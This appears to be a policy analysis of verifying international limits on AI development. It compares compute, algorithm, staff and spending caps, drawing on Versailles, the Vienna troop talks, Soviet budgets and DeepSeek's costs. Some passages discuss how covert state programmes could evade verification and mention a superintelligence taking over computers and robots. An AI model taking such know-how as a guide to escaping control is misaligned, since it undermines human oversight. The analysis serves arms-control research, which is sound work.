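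AI 2040 estimates that a third of the progress would be hard to copy even if everything were published. Anyone can reuse a new model design or a better training procedure, but a huge library of training exercises is harder to move, and some methods work only on particular hardware or at a scale that a hidden programme could not reach. The forecasters say they are not security experts and would welcome better estimates, especially of how quickly the methods would leak.

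How much a hidden programme gains from leaks depends on how fast declared developers make progress, as well as on the fraction that leaks. If efficiency improves by a factor of g every year and a fraction f of that growth leaks, a hidden programme gains a factor of g^(5f) over five years.

| Regime | Fraction leaked | Hidden gain if g = 3 | Hidden gain if g = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 40 times | 3.9 times |
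| Filtered transparency | 47% | 13 times | 2.6 times |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 2.2 times | 1.3 times |

AI 2040 argues, roughly, that publishing all research while holding progress to 1.5 times a year would help a covert programme less than guarding research that advances threefold a year. The forecasters consider it incredibly difficult to protect algorithms from a capable state, so they would prevent leaks mainly by making fewer discoveries. They also worry more about bad regulation than about covert programmes, and expect public research to improve regulation. Complete algorithmic security would prevent leaks better if it worked, but it requires confining researchers for years.

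Openly released models give a covert programme a further advantage, because a state could store as many copies as it liked before any deal. One reader objected that newly published techniques might make these old models dangerous. The gains in the table apply to the stored models too, since a state could combine a downloaded model with each new method.

Plan A would also keep the newest models available to the public, while their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) stayed in guarded data centres. A covert programme could question these models and train its own on the answers. The estimates of catch-up progress, 16 to 60 times a year, suggest how much this could help. This help would eventually run out under MIRI's draft treaty, but under Plan A the public models keep improving until the mid-2030s.

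This makes the branch's date of about 2043 for expert-level AI look late. The reader who questioned the timeline pointed out that such AI would have been in everyday use for years by then. The forecaster accepted that leaks were an open question but did not say what a programme could learn by questioning public models. Copying those models would not be enough to reach superintelligence, but it could spare a covert programme much of the work leading up to it.

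Stealing the weights would help even more. Astral Codex Ten says the data centres' connections would be so slow that copying a model out would take decades. The transparency plan proposes a limit of about one megabyte a second. At that rate, copying 300 terabytes would take about ten years, but a one-terabyte model would take less than twelve days. The speed limit alone would therefore do little to protect a model of that size, though a thief would still have to disguise the data because the plan makes all outgoing traffic public.

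A sudden discovery could invalidate all these timelines. One reader argued that a human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of one H100, so 1.5 million H100s could in principle run more than a million minds. Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude, and nobody knows how to build such a mind. Even so, the hidden chips might be more than enough for a programme with much better methods.

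In the discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a commenter replies that leaps which work with far less compute than the frontier uses have been rare, and asks why Plan A would make them more common. That is a fair answer for any one year, but if the yearly chance were 2%, the chance of at least one such leap in ten years would be 18%.

### Whether to restrain compute or algorithms

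AI 2040 favours improving AI through more compute rather than new methods, because a covert programme cannot copy a data centre. A new method would reach such a programme quickly, and no government could take it back. In the scenario, the participating countries steer developers so that most gains come from larger training runs.

Declared compute also grows so much that any fixed hidden stock becomes a tiny share of the world total. A stock of 500,000 H100-equivalents starts at 1/400 of the total. It falls to 1/40,000 after the hundredfold growth that Davidson describes by 2033, and to 1/4,000,000 after a further hundredfold growth by 2040. The hidden programme can then run far less AI than its rivals, though this does not slow its own progress.

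Astral Codex Ten adds another reason to hold algorithms back. Once ordinary university hardware can train a dangerous model, nobody can verify a deal, because a few scattered machines would be enough to break it. Suppose training such a model takes 500,000 chips today. If efficiency triples every year, the number needed will fall to 1,000 in less than six years. If efficiency grows 1.5 times a year, that will take about fifteen years.

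Davidson's objection in Forethought concerns the declared chips. He worries about an intelligence explosion, the very rapid progress that might follow once AI systems do AI research themselves. He cites the forecasters' estimate that ten times as much compute makes it about five times as fast. If the deal failed in 2033, with a hundred times the compute, the explosion would be 25 times as fast, so a process that would have taken a year would take two weeks. If it failed in 2040, with ten thousand times the compute, the explosion would be about 600 times as fast, and the same process would take less than a day.

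The forecasters are confident that a covert programme with few chips would be slow because they think progress depends heavily on compute. For the same reason, they expect a country with many chips that breaks the deal to progress fast. If compute matters less than they think, breaking the deal is less dangerous but covert programmes are more dangerous. For example, if ten times the compute made progress only 3.5 times as fast, an explosion in 2033 would take a month instead of two weeks, but a covert programme with 500,000 chips would do a year of the leader's work in seven years instead of 18.

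*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* lists the criticism among the constructive ones. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* gives mutually assured compute destruction as part of the forecasters' answer. Each side would put its newest data centres where the other could destroy them, with American ones in Mongolia, for example. A country that left the deal would then expect to lose the chips it hoped to use.

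The threatened attack would have to come very quickly. If an intelligence explosion takes two weeks, the other side has only days to notice the breach, decide that it is real and attack, and by 2040 it would have hours. One reader also recalled that no government started a preventive war against the Soviet nuclear programme, although people seriously advocated one. He expected countries to cheat in small, deniable steps, none of them serious enough to justify an attack. The arrangement looks more useful against an open withdrawal than against a gradual collapse.

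How much this matters depends on how likely the deal is to fail. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports the forecasters' own estimate of a roughly 48% chance that the deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. An impaired deal might still keep the chips under threat, so the chance of the race Davidson fears is lower than 48%, but still high for a plan that multiplies the world's compute by thousands.

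One alternative, "Plan A*", reverses the priorities by restricting the supply of chips heavily and letting algorithms advance. A contributor to the scenario described it in the launch discussion hosted by the AI Futures Project. He thought it would often give a delay of 15 to 30 years on its own, and one reply ranked it among about five plans that could compete with Plan A. If each tenfold cut in research compute slows research sixfold, stretching one year of research to 15 would require cutting compute to about 3% of what developers would otherwise have, and stretching it to 30 would require cutting it to about 1.3%. Governments that acted earlier, with several years of research still to go, could get the same delay from a milder limit.

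Governments may also be better at controlling chips than ideas. A critic of Plan A imagined an Indian company publishing a paper on a training dataset that makes its model subtly smarter. American regulators, busy with other complaints about AI, take months to react, and by then other companies have copied the technique. The critic doubted that such regulation could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two. The scenario is invented, but Plan A does need regulators to catch such techniques before they spread, which no regulator has ever attempted.

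Plan A* has the drawback of helping a covert programme in two ways. If governments froze the world's stock of chips near its level at the end of 2025, about 22 million H100-equivalents, a hidden stock of 500,000 would be 2.3% of it instead of 0.25%. Better algorithms would also continue to leak. The plan's advantage is that far fewer chips would be available for a race if the agreement failed.

Another participant in the launch discussion wanted governments to punish researchers for sharing discoveries, and American and Chinese officials to watch each other's laboratories. Someone replied that both governments would then know any very efficient method and could each use it in secret. Keeping methods from the public would do little to constrain the two states best able to hide chips. One of the forecasters was open to stricter limits if the political will existed, but thought they would make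 it harder for the public to judge the risks.

The third option, Plan S, shuts down large-scale AI research. The AI Futures Project calls it a serious proposal that might be better than Plan A. Its main weakness is that the shutdown would probably fail eventually. One reader warned that if chip factories had kept expanding in the meantime, the world would resume the race with much more compute. This is the same objection that Davidson raised.

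Some readers therefore proposed destroying much of the chip supply chain as well, including the most advanced factories and the machines used in them. One guessed that rebuilding it and training advanced AI again would take 10 to 20 years, enough time to negotiate another deal. China has reportedly been trying to build its own version of the most advanced lithography machine since about 2019 and hopes to make working chips with it in 2028. That suggests a state starting without the machines would need around a decade, though one that had kept its engineers and designs might need less.

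One of the forecasters thought a critic's proposal to dismantle the industry might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried about covert programmes. A hidden stock of 100,000 chips could support the most powerful AI programme anywhere in a world that had given up advanced chips, though it would give a country little advantage over rivals with billions. He suggested that by 2040 the programme's methods might be ten or a hundred times as efficient as in 2030, and that it might be only a few years from automating AI research. The critic replied that a superintelligence in such a world would also find fewer computers and robots to take over, and would have to build its own where others could see and bomb them. The forecaster did not think it was obvious which plan was better.

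## Limits on staff: troop ceilings and AI laboratories

*AI 2040* and the alternatives its readers proposed restrict chips, methods or both. A state short of chips might try to compensate with more researchers, and if they can easily replace compute, an agreement would have to limit staff as well. Governments have no experience of limiting AI developers' staff, but they have tried to cap each other's armies. Two attempts in the twentieth century ran into trouble over who counted as a soldier.

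### The German army after 1919

The Treaty of Versailles, which the victors of the First World War imposed on Germany, capped the German army at 100,000 men. No more than 4,000 of them could be officers, and no more than 300 of those officers could work in the war ministries. The treaty also abolished the Great General Staff, the body of officers that had planned Germany's wars, and banned any similar organisation.

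The drafters expected Germany to hide soldiers in other jobs, so they had to limit those jobs too. The State Department's *Effectives and cadres of the German Army*, an annotated text of these articles, sets out the limits. Germany had to cut the army's civilian administrators to a tenth of the number in its 1913 budget. It could employ no more customs officers, forest guards and coastguards than in 1913, and its police could grow only as fast as the local population. None of these people could assemble for military training.

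The Allies soon changed these limits. In 1920 the Conference of Ambassadors, an Allied body that handled the treaty's enforcement, allowed Germany to add 70,000 men to its order police, for a total of 150,000. In 1926 it fixed the whole police force at 140,000, which was still larger than the army. At the same time it reclassified 15,000 forest guards and night watchmen, who kept their jobs but no longer counted as police.

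The Conference also ruled in 1926 that senior officers could make up at most a fifth of all officers, and non-commissioned officers at most a quarter of the enlisted men. An army at full strength could therefore have up to 800 senior officers and 24,000 non-commissioned officers. The limits were probably meant to stop Germany from filling its small army with leaders who could later command a much bigger one.

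Turnover was another way around the cap. Article 174 of the treaty required soldiers to enlist for twelve years and allowed no more than 5% of the army to leave early in any year. Without these limits, Germany could have replaced all its soldiers every year and had a million trained men after ten years, without ever having more than 100,000 in uniform.

Germany got around the ban on the General Staff by reorganising it. The operations section became the Truppenamt, or Troop Office, inside the defence ministry, and other sections moved to other government departments. The Allies could count officers but could not stop them from planning under another title. The Truppenamt's first head, Hans von Seeckt, began rewriting the army's doctrine.

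Germany missed the March 1920 deadline for cutting its army to 100,000 men, and the Allies extended it to January 1921. In March 1931 the Conference of Ambassadors was still dissatisfied with the results for the army and the police. Four years later Germany announced conscription and an army of 36 divisions, although the treaty had allowed only ten. The Council of the League of Nations condemned the breach, and Germany rejected the resolution.

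For over a decade, the cap probably kept the German army much smaller than its leaders wanted. It also left them with a core of experienced professionals to build on when they abandoned the treaty. A cap on AI staff could likewise leave a laboratory with a skilled core to build on, because a laboratory allowed only 200 researchers would keep its best 200.

### Counting troops in Vienna

Versailles imposed limits on a defeated country, but NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact negotiated as equals when they began talks in Vienna in October 1973. They aimed to reduce their forces in the two Germanies, the Benelux countries, Poland and Czechoslovakia. By 1978 both sides had accepted a ceiling of about 700,000 ground troops each, but they could not agree on how many the Warsaw Pact already had.

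| | Eastern figures | Western estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Warsaw Pact ground troops, January 1976 | 805,000 | 962,000 |
| Cut needed to reach 700,000 | 105,000 | 262,000 |

The Eastern total was only 16% below the Western one, but the cut it implied was 60% smaller. If the East had withdrawn 105,000 troops and the Western estimate was right, the Warsaw Pact would still have been 157,000 over the limit.

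Different counting rules may explain part of the gap. *Negotiating European Security* (Brady, 1981) describes how the West counted everyone in army uniform, while the East counted people who did the work that ground forces normally do. A man in army uniform with some other job would appear only in the Western count.

*Limiting Conventional Forces in Europe*, a 1985 study from the National Defense University, breaks down the gap by country. About 80,000 of the disputed men were Polish troops whom the East did not consider active combat forces. Another 50,000 or so, equivalent to more than four divisions, were Soviet troops whom the East had not accounted for at all. Smaller differences over East German and Czechoslovak troops could have come from definitions or from ordinary errors in Western intelligence.

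Negotiators could in principle have settled the Polish question by agreeing on a definition. The missing Soviet troops were a more serious problem, because the East might have omitted them to deceive the West. To distinguish deception from a difference in definitions, the West asked for figures on individual divisions. The East replied that the West was using the dispute to learn how Warsaw Pact forces were organised. Brady points out that the West could not promise that the extra detail would resolve anything. Both sides updated their figures in 1980, but the gap was still about 150,000 troops.

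The Western governments were not entirely sure of their own estimate. A record released by the CIA instructed American delegates at a conference on the troop data to reserve their position if the other delegations voted for totals well above those agreed in June. The CIA's *MBFR* (1977) warned that limits on Soviet troops and tanks would be hard to verify without inspections on the ground, which both the Soviet Union and West Germany opposed. (MBFR, short for "mutual and balanced force reductions", was the West's name for the talks.) The CIA's *Intelligence and the MBFR Talks* treats proving a violation as a more important problem than detecting one.

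To get around the dispute, Washington later considered postponing agreement on the totals if Moscow accepted verifiable reductions, according to another CIA document. Inspectors can count soldiers who leave much more easily than those who stay. They would then know the size of the cut, but not whether the remaining force was below the ceiling.

Greater openness did not end the disagreement either. In July 1988 the Soviet defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, told his Warsaw Pact colleagues that nothing could be kept secret any more and that false figures would expose them to accusations of lying, according to a record of the meeting published by the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media. The Warsaw Pact released its figures the following January, and the Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Reveals Troop Strength Data* compared them with NATO's. The Warsaw Pact counted 3.6 million troops of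 its own and 3.7 million for NATO, whereas NATO had counted 3.1 million for the Warsaw Pact and 2.2 million for itself. The Warsaw Pact included naval and air force personnel, which accounted for most of the difference and helped turn a large Eastern advantage into a slight Western one.

The Vienna talks ended in February 1989 without a treaty. The negotiations that replaced them succeeded within two years by concentrating on equipment. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe limited tanks, artillery and three other kinds of heavy weapon, and a separate political agreement limited troops in 1992. The political climate had also improved a great deal by 1990, so the choice of equipment was not the only reason for success. But equipment is simpler to inspect, because an inspector who finds a tank or an AI chip does not have to ask what job it does.

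Agreed thresholds can still fail when one side supplies the count. The Vienna Document, a European agreement on military openness, requires states to invite foreign observers to exercises with more than 13,000 troops. *Zapad-2017*, an analysis by the British defence institute RUSI, describes an exercise for which Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops. The Polish General Staff estimated 100,000, Lithuania 140,000 and Ukraine 240,000. All three thought the declared figure was false, but their estimates differed by up to 140,000.

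### Whom a cap on AI staff would count

AI research teams are much smaller than armies. Eight people wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, and 31 wrote OpenAI's 2020 paper on its language model GPT-3. OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023, eight months after it released GPT-4. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic have since grown to thousands of employees each, many of them in sales, customer support and other jobs outside research.

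DeepSeek reached a similar level with far fewer people. Its technical report on DeepSeek-V3, a strong model from December 2024, lists about 200 contributors. The core research team was smaller, since the list includes people who labelled data or worked on business and compliance.

These figures are hard to compare because contributor lists can include people who have left or who helped only briefly, while company headcounts include employees who do no research. Developers rarely publish the number of people who do research full time, so Whitfill and Wu had to work with mixed headcounts.

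A cap meant to constrain a team like DeepSeek's would have to be below 200 people. At that level, the definition of staff could matter more than the number. Suppose a laboratory has 1,500 employees, of whom 250 do research and 150 keep its computers running. It also pays 400 contractors to label data, borrows 30 researchers from a government ministry and employs 50 academics one day a week.

- A count of everyone on the payroll, like the West's count of uniforms, gives 1,500 if the contractors, borrowed staff and academics are paid separately.
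- A count of the laboratory's own researchers gives 250.
- A count of everyone who contributes to its models, like the East's count of functions, gives 840 if five part-time academics equal one full-time researcher.

The payroll count is the easiest to check but also the easiest to evade, because a government could move researchers to a university or ministry, much as Germany moved its planners to the Truppenamt. A count by function would include them, but inspectors would have to learn what each person does. That would lose much of the advantage of an input limit, which is supposed to spare a secret laboratory from explaining its work.

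A staff cap that included contractors who label data would mostly restrict routine work, but if it excluded all contractors, a laboratory could hire its researchers as contractors. Chip engineers are even harder to classify. An engineer at Nvidia or Huawei who makes training software faster helps every laboratory that uses the company's chips, without working for any of them. Academics who publish their results also help laboratories they have no connection with, including covert ones.

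A headcount taken on a single date can miss borrowed staff. A large technology company could lend its AI laboratory 500 engineers for a month and take them back before the inspectors arrived. Negotiators could instead cap total working time over a year, but that would require records of how people in the rest of the company spent their days.

A more practical rule might limit how many people can use a declared data centre. Frontier researchers need access to large numbers of chips, and inspectors could compare user accounts with building passes and salary records. People could share accounts, and those who only advise or read results would not appear in these records. Still, the rule would link each counted person to something inspectors can already find.

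Turnover would be harder to restrict than it was in 1919. A laboratory with 200 researchers on one-year contracts could train 1,000 people in five years without exceeding its cap. The Versailles solution, long compulsory service, would mean forbidding AI researchers to change jobs, which few democracies would accept.

Harack and colleagues argue that states can verify controls on chips more easily than controls on data or algorithms because chips are physical objects. Researchers are physical too, but they can think about a problem at home, advise a former colleague or take what they know to another country. This makes a staff cap much harder to verify than a chip cap, even before AI systems start doing the researchers' work.

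### AI agents as research labour

Laboratories now use AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps, for some of their own research. A cap on human staff does not limit these agents. If a programme has H researchers and N agents, and each agent does a fraction q of one researcher's work, its effective research labour is

L = H + qN.

Agents need chips to run on. If the programme sets aside K_A chips for them and each agent occupies c chips, then N = K_A/c and

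L = H + qK_A/c.

A staff cap limits only H, while a compute cap limits the second term. A compute cap also forces the programme to divide its chips between running agents and running experiments, because a chip cannot do both at once.

With an elasticity of 1 and equal weights, the production function from the first section gives research effort as the square root of the product of labour and the chips left for experiments. Suppose each agent occupies one chip and does half of one researcher's work, and the programme divides its chips between agents and experiments to maximise research effort. The table shows how much research effort the programme would lose if a new rule cut its staff from 1,000 to 100.

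| Chips | Loss without agents | Loss with agents |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 68% | 68% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 58% |
| 10,000 | 68% | 15% |

With 10,000 chips and 100 researchers, the programme does best by giving 4,900 chips to agents, which raises its effective labour from 100 to 2,550. With only 100 chips, it does best with no agents, because the loss of experiments would outweigh the gain in labour. On these assumptions, a staff cap has little effect on a programme with plenty of compute but still slows one that is already short of it.

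The result depends heavily on how much supervision agents need. If one researcher can supervise at most five agents, 100 researchers can use only 500, however many chips they have. The loss in the last row then rises from 15% to 57%. A staff cap could therefore work fairly well for years and then lose most of its effect when agents stopped needing supervision. A negotiator would not know in advance when that would happen.

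The evidence from 2026 suggests that agents still need people, though less than before. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and people still supervised the work. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), OpenAI found that over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully had needed human intervention.

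If agents did 26% of the work without help and people did the rest, a cap of 100 researchers would allow only as much work as 135 could do before. The real gain from this source is probably smaller, since people supervise the work that Claude leads. The gain grows quickly at higher shares. At 90%, 100 people could do the work of 1,000 if they had enough chips.

Cunningham and colleagues left open how well labour can replace compute, but that question could matter less for a compute cap if AI agents do the work. Agents run on chips, so a programme that loses chips has less labour as well as less compute, and it cannot make up for the loss by adding more agents.

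This argument has two gaps. First, a programme could rent agents that run on another company's chips, which its own cap would not cover, though it would then have to show that company some of its work. Second, the number of chips per agent, c, falls as methods improve. If c halved every year, the same chips could run 32 times as many agents after five years, so even a strict compute cap would allow more research labour each year.

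### What people reveal

Staff may be more useful to an agreement as a source of evidence than as a number to cap. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent ways to verify rules on large-scale AI work, and three of them rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They consider the first two relatively simple and whistleblower programmes ready to use. They think the methods that rely on chips and sensors still need research. Harack and colleagues also list access to personnel as a component of a verification system.

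These methods can detect violations that counting chips would miss. An employee may know that a laboratory has hidden a data centre, or that it is using a declared one for a forbidden purpose. Baker and colleagues want whistleblowing to be narrow in scope and not public, so that employees can report a violation without exposing other secrets. They also discuss how to protect whistleblowers from their own government, which would be the hardest part if that government were running the covert programme.

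Baker and colleagues caution that a whistleblower programme's effectiveness depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are. A simple model shows how strongly. If n people know about a covert programme for t years, and each has an independent yearly chance p of reporting it, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − p)^(nt).

Over five years, this gives:

| People who know | p = 1 in 10,000 | p = 1 in 1,000 | p = 1 in 100 |
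|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 200 | 10% | 63% | over 99% |
| 2,000 | 63% | over 99% | over 99% |

Nobody knows the right value of p, and it would vary greatly between countries. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people for over fifteen years before a defector revealed its scale, which suggests a chance well below the lowest in the table. People also do not decide independently, because one brutal punishment can silence everyone else.

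In this model, the risk of exposure depends on n multiplied by t, so 100 people working for ten years are as likely to be exposed as 200 people working for five. A small team is safer only if it needs less human work in total. That could happen if agents did most of the work, or if a shortage of chips meant that extra researchers would achieve little. At an elasticity of 0.5, a programme with 1% of its rival's compute would gain almost nothing from ten times the staff but would have ten times as many potential informants, so its leaders would have good reason to keep the team small.

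A staff cap could therefore make verification harder. If a treaty limited each lawful secret laboratory to 200 people instead of 2,000, far fewer employees could report that the laboratory was breaking other rules. If each employee had a 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting a violation in any given year, the chance of at least one report within five years would fall from near certainty to 63%.

Secret organisations also limit what their own staff know. *Secret Innovation* (Joseph and Poznansky, 2024) distinguishes external secrecy, which keeps information from outsiders, from internal secrecy, which keeps it from colleagues and even superiors. Intelligence agencies need internal secrecy because foreign spies may have infiltrated them and employees may leak. For a covert AI programme, the relevant n is the number of people who know enough to recognise a violation. The technicians who maintain the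 cooling equipment might not know enough, but they could still reveal that the site exists.

This weakens interviews as well. Baker and colleagues hope that interviewers would notice inconsistencies between people's accounts, and say the method's success depends on whether accomplices can lie undetected. Some interviewees, though, would not need to lie. In Joseph and Poznansky's formal model, a manager may choose not to monitor researchers even when monitoring costs nothing, because ignorance protects the manager from blame. The director of a national laboratory could then honestly deny a violation, and even a perfect lie detector would not reveal it. Inspectors would have to interview the researchers, which requires knowing who they are.

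Joseph and Poznansky are mainly interested in why secretive agencies produce radical inventions. They give satellites, lithium-iodine batteries and the internet as examples of ideas that came from small, secretive teams in national security agencies. In an open agency, a manager who hears of a risky or controversial idea may refuse even a pilot study for fear of the political consequences. In a secretive one, researchers can run the pilot first, at greater personal risk, and approach the manager once they have evidence that the idea works.

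The two main cases are CORONA, the first American reconnaissance satellite programme, and MKULTRA, the CIA's attempt to master mind control. Other examples include failures such as an attempt to turn cats into listening devices. A formal model and a few chosen cases cannot show how often secret teams succeed. But the theory suggests that secrecy changes which ideas get tested, and that these will include some that an open organisation would have rejected as too dangerous.

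The advantage applies mainly to a project's early stages. Joseph and Poznansky observe that once a project grows, even secretive agencies may share information more widely to improve it. A small AI team could discover a better training method on a modest number of chips, as the eight researchers behind the transformer did in the open. To turn the method into a frontier system, the team would need many more chips and people to run them, which would make it easier to find. A staff cap high enough to allow useful AI research would not prevent a team of eight from making the discovery.

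Intelligence agencies could also track leading researchers. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. Similar signs in AI might be several well-known specialists leaving their jobs within a few months or moving to the same remote town. A halt in publishing would be weak evidence by itself today, since many companies no longer let their researchers publish their best work.

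Such tracking would work best against a programme that recruited famous researchers. A state could avoid it by hiring recent graduates, or by leaving its leading researchers in their public jobs and asking them to advise in secret. The tracking would also require governments to watch scientists who had done nothing wrong. Inspectors could use the results, like satellite images, mostly to decide where to look, and would still need access to the site to establish what anyone was doing there.

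## Limits on spending: Soviet budgets, DeepSeek and thresholds in law

A limit on total spending would cover chips and staff together, so a programme could not get around it by replacing one with the other. It would also spare inspectors from deciding who counts as a researcher, but they would still have to decide what counts as spending and what prices to use, then check the programme owner's own accounts. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union repeatedly proposed limits on military budgets while hiding most of its own military spending.

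### The proposal to cut military budgets by 10%

In 1973 the Soviet Union proposed that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council each cut their military budgets by 10% and spend part of the savings on aid to developing countries. The General Assembly called on them to do so. According to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Reduction of military budgets* (1988), the other four permanent members opposed the idea.

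The UN General Assembly passed a companion resolution, *Reduction of the military budgets of the States permanent members* (1973), by 93 votes to 2 with 26 abstentions. The United Nations' *Group of experts on the reduction of military budgets* (1974) delivered the resulting study that September. China refused to take part. In a letter the United Nations circulated in August 1974, the Chinese delegation called the Soviet proposal "an out-and-out fraud" to cover up an arms build-up.

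Western governments never took these proposals seriously either. Becker (1977), in *Soviet proposals for international reduction of military budgets*, explains that Moscow offered no way to compare budgets or verify the cuts. He argues that a spending limit requires at least as much information as a limit on missiles, and that satellites and other remote methods cannot supply it.

The UN experts had to define a military budget, because governments disagreed about whether to include pensions, border guards or military research. After more studies and a trial with volunteer countries, the General Assembly introduced a standard reporting form in December 1980. Governments enter what they spend on operations, on procurement and construction, and on research, with separate figures for each branch of the armed forces. Reporting was voluntary and nobody audited the figures. The Soviet Union, whose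 proposal had started the process, did not fill in the form for most of the 1980s, and no agreement to cut budgets followed.

### What the published Soviet budget left out

Throughout the 1970s and early 1980s, the published Soviet defence budget stayed between 17 and 18 billion rubles a year. *How Much Did the Soviets Really Spend on Defence?* (Harrison, 2003) calls it "a transparent lie". Two former Soviet officials later explained that the government had moved weapons purchases and military research to the part of the state budget that financed the civilian economy, so the published figure covered mainly the running costs of the armed forces.

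Moscow had already falsified its military budgets from 1931 to 1933 to influence the disarmament talks in Geneva. According to an account from the Hoover Institution, two-thirds of Soviet defence spending was under civilian headings by 1932. The government went back to publishing mostly truthful figures in 1936, when it no longer expected disarmament and had nothing to gain from looking weak.

Harrison compares estimates of Soviet military spending for 1980. The table's last column shows what a 10% cut in the published budget (1.7 billion rubles) would have meant under each estimate.

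| Source of the estimate | Billion rubles | Share of gross national product (GNP) | Size of the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget published at the time | 17.1 | 2.8% | 10% |
| Stockholm International Peace Research Institute | 48.7 | 7.9% | 3.5% |
| Soviet figure as restated after 1989 | 48.9 | 7.9% | 3.5% |
| Dmitri Steinberg, an independent scholar | 81.2 | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| CIA | 94 | 15.2% | 1.8% |
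| US Defense Intelligence Agency, high estimate | 107 | 17.3% | 1.6% |

Moscow could have carried out the cut in full while increasing its hidden spending by more than it saved. A document that reached a British scholar in the early 1990s gives a higher total than any in the table, though Harrison cannot be certain that it is genuine.

### How the CIA doubled its estimate

The CIA estimated Soviet military spending by counting tanks, aircraft, troops and other resources, working out what each would cost, and adding up the results. It ignored the published budget. This method did not require access to the hidden accounts, but it did require prices, which the Soviet state set itself and rarely published.

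In 1976 the CIA roughly doubled its estimate of Soviet defence spending, mostly because it had decided that Soviet weapons cost more rubles than it had assumed, not because it had found more weapons. Harrison reports that a leaked Soviet figure of 50 billion rubles for 1970 was more than twice the CIA's earlier estimate for that year. The CIA said it would have made the revision anyway when it updated its prices. Its critics did not believe this and complained that it withheld the prices and quantities they needed to check its work. Britain also revised its estimate, and the defence secretary gave Parliament a new figure of 11–12% of Soviet GNP (Hansard, 1976).

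Suppose a treaty had capped Soviet military spending at 30 billion rubles in 1970. Spending on the same army would have been comfortably under the cap when calculated with the CIA's old prices, but about 20 billion rubles over it with the new ones.

Estimates of Soviet defence spending also depended on what was counted. *Intelligence Assessment Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency* puts the 1977 total at 53–58 billion rubles if it covered the same items as the American defence budget, and at 58–63 billion on a broader definition that Soviet practice might require. The 5-billion-ruble difference is almost as much as a 10% cut would have saved.

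### The admission of 1989

By the late 1980s, Mikhail Gorbachev wanted the West to trust him on arms control, but the published Soviet defence budget made that harder. Soviet officials first conceded that the budget was incomplete. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported one such statement, that the official figure of 20.2 billion rubles excluded arms purchases.

Replacing the figure took much longer. Senior Russian military sources later said that only four people in the country had known the true total, and some Western observers suspected that nobody did. According to the Hoover Institution, the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a Soviet defence official and arms negotiator, show that in 1987 the Communist Party secretary responsible for the defence industry suggested making up a suitable number. The number was to include the 20 billion already published and be "not worse" than Western countries'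 spending as a share of GNP.

Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the general staff, opposed disclosure because he thought the true figure would look too low. Conscripts and weapons were cheap in the Soviet Union, so foreigners would not believe that such a budget could pay for a superpower's army. Moscow would then have to reveal its wages, prices and subsidies to defend the figure. He also worried that foreign customers would learn how little Soviet weapons cost to make.

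In May 1989 Gorbachev announced a defence budget of 77.3 billion rubles for that year, 3.8 times the published figure. The Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Puts Military Budget at $119 Billion* reported that the new total included weapons purchases and military research. It also quoted Akhromeyev as saying that "for the first time, we know ourselves what we are spending".

CIA analysts thought true Soviet military spending could be 130 to 160 billion rubles once they allowed for subsidies to the arms industry, and suspected that the Soviet government still did not know how large those subsidies were. Experts also told reporters that the conversion to $119 billion meant almost nothing, because the armed forces could get materials that civilian firms could not buy at any price. Wages distorted the comparison too, since a conscript earned 7 rubles a month, or about $12, and paying him an American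 wage would have made the budget much larger without making the army any stronger.

Honest officials could therefore have produced very different totals for the same army. Enforcing a ceiling on military spending would have required first settling which items it covered and what prices to use. Even then, Moscow could have kept moving purchases to civilian ministries. According to the Hoover Institution's account, disclosing Soviet force levels and deployments mattered more to the 1991 nuclear arms treaty than disclosing the budget.

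### What DeepSeek spent

A private AI company can also produce very different totals without lying, depending on which costs it counts. DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model, from December 2024, puts the cost of training at $5.576 million. DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The report states that the figure leaves out earlier research and experiments.

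In January 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion, and that running them would cost another $944 million. DeepSeek has not confirmed the estimate. It covers chips that DeepSeek shared with its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, so some of the spending went on trading and serving customers.

The server figure is nearly 290 times the training figure, yet both could be right. The table applies a hypothetical cap of $100 million a year to each way of counting. The second row uses the hardware prices in Rahman's study of distributed training, which come to about $50,000 per H100, including its share of the server and network. The last two rows assume that servers last four years.

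| What counts as spending | DeepSeek's figure | Under a $100 million yearly cap |
|---|---|---|
| Rental value of V3's training run | $5.6 million | Allowed about 18 times a year |
| Purchase of the 2,048 chips used for it | About $100 million | Right at the limit |
| Yearly share of all servers | About $400 million | Four times over |
| Yearly share of servers and running costs | About $640 million | More than six times over |

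None of these rows includes researchers' salaries. DeepSeek later published a still smaller number, $294,000, for turning V3 into its reasoning model R1. That covers only the additional training, not everything DeepSeek had spent to create V3.

A cap on the cost of training runs would not restrict most of DeepSeek's resources. A cap on all server spending would come closer to limiting what the company can do, but auditors would then need to separate DeepSeek's research from its customer service and from the trading of its parent, High-Flyer. High-Flyer could also own the servers and let DeepSeek use them without charge, and DeepSeek's accounts would then show no spending on them.

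### Chips, staff and energy in a laboratory's budget

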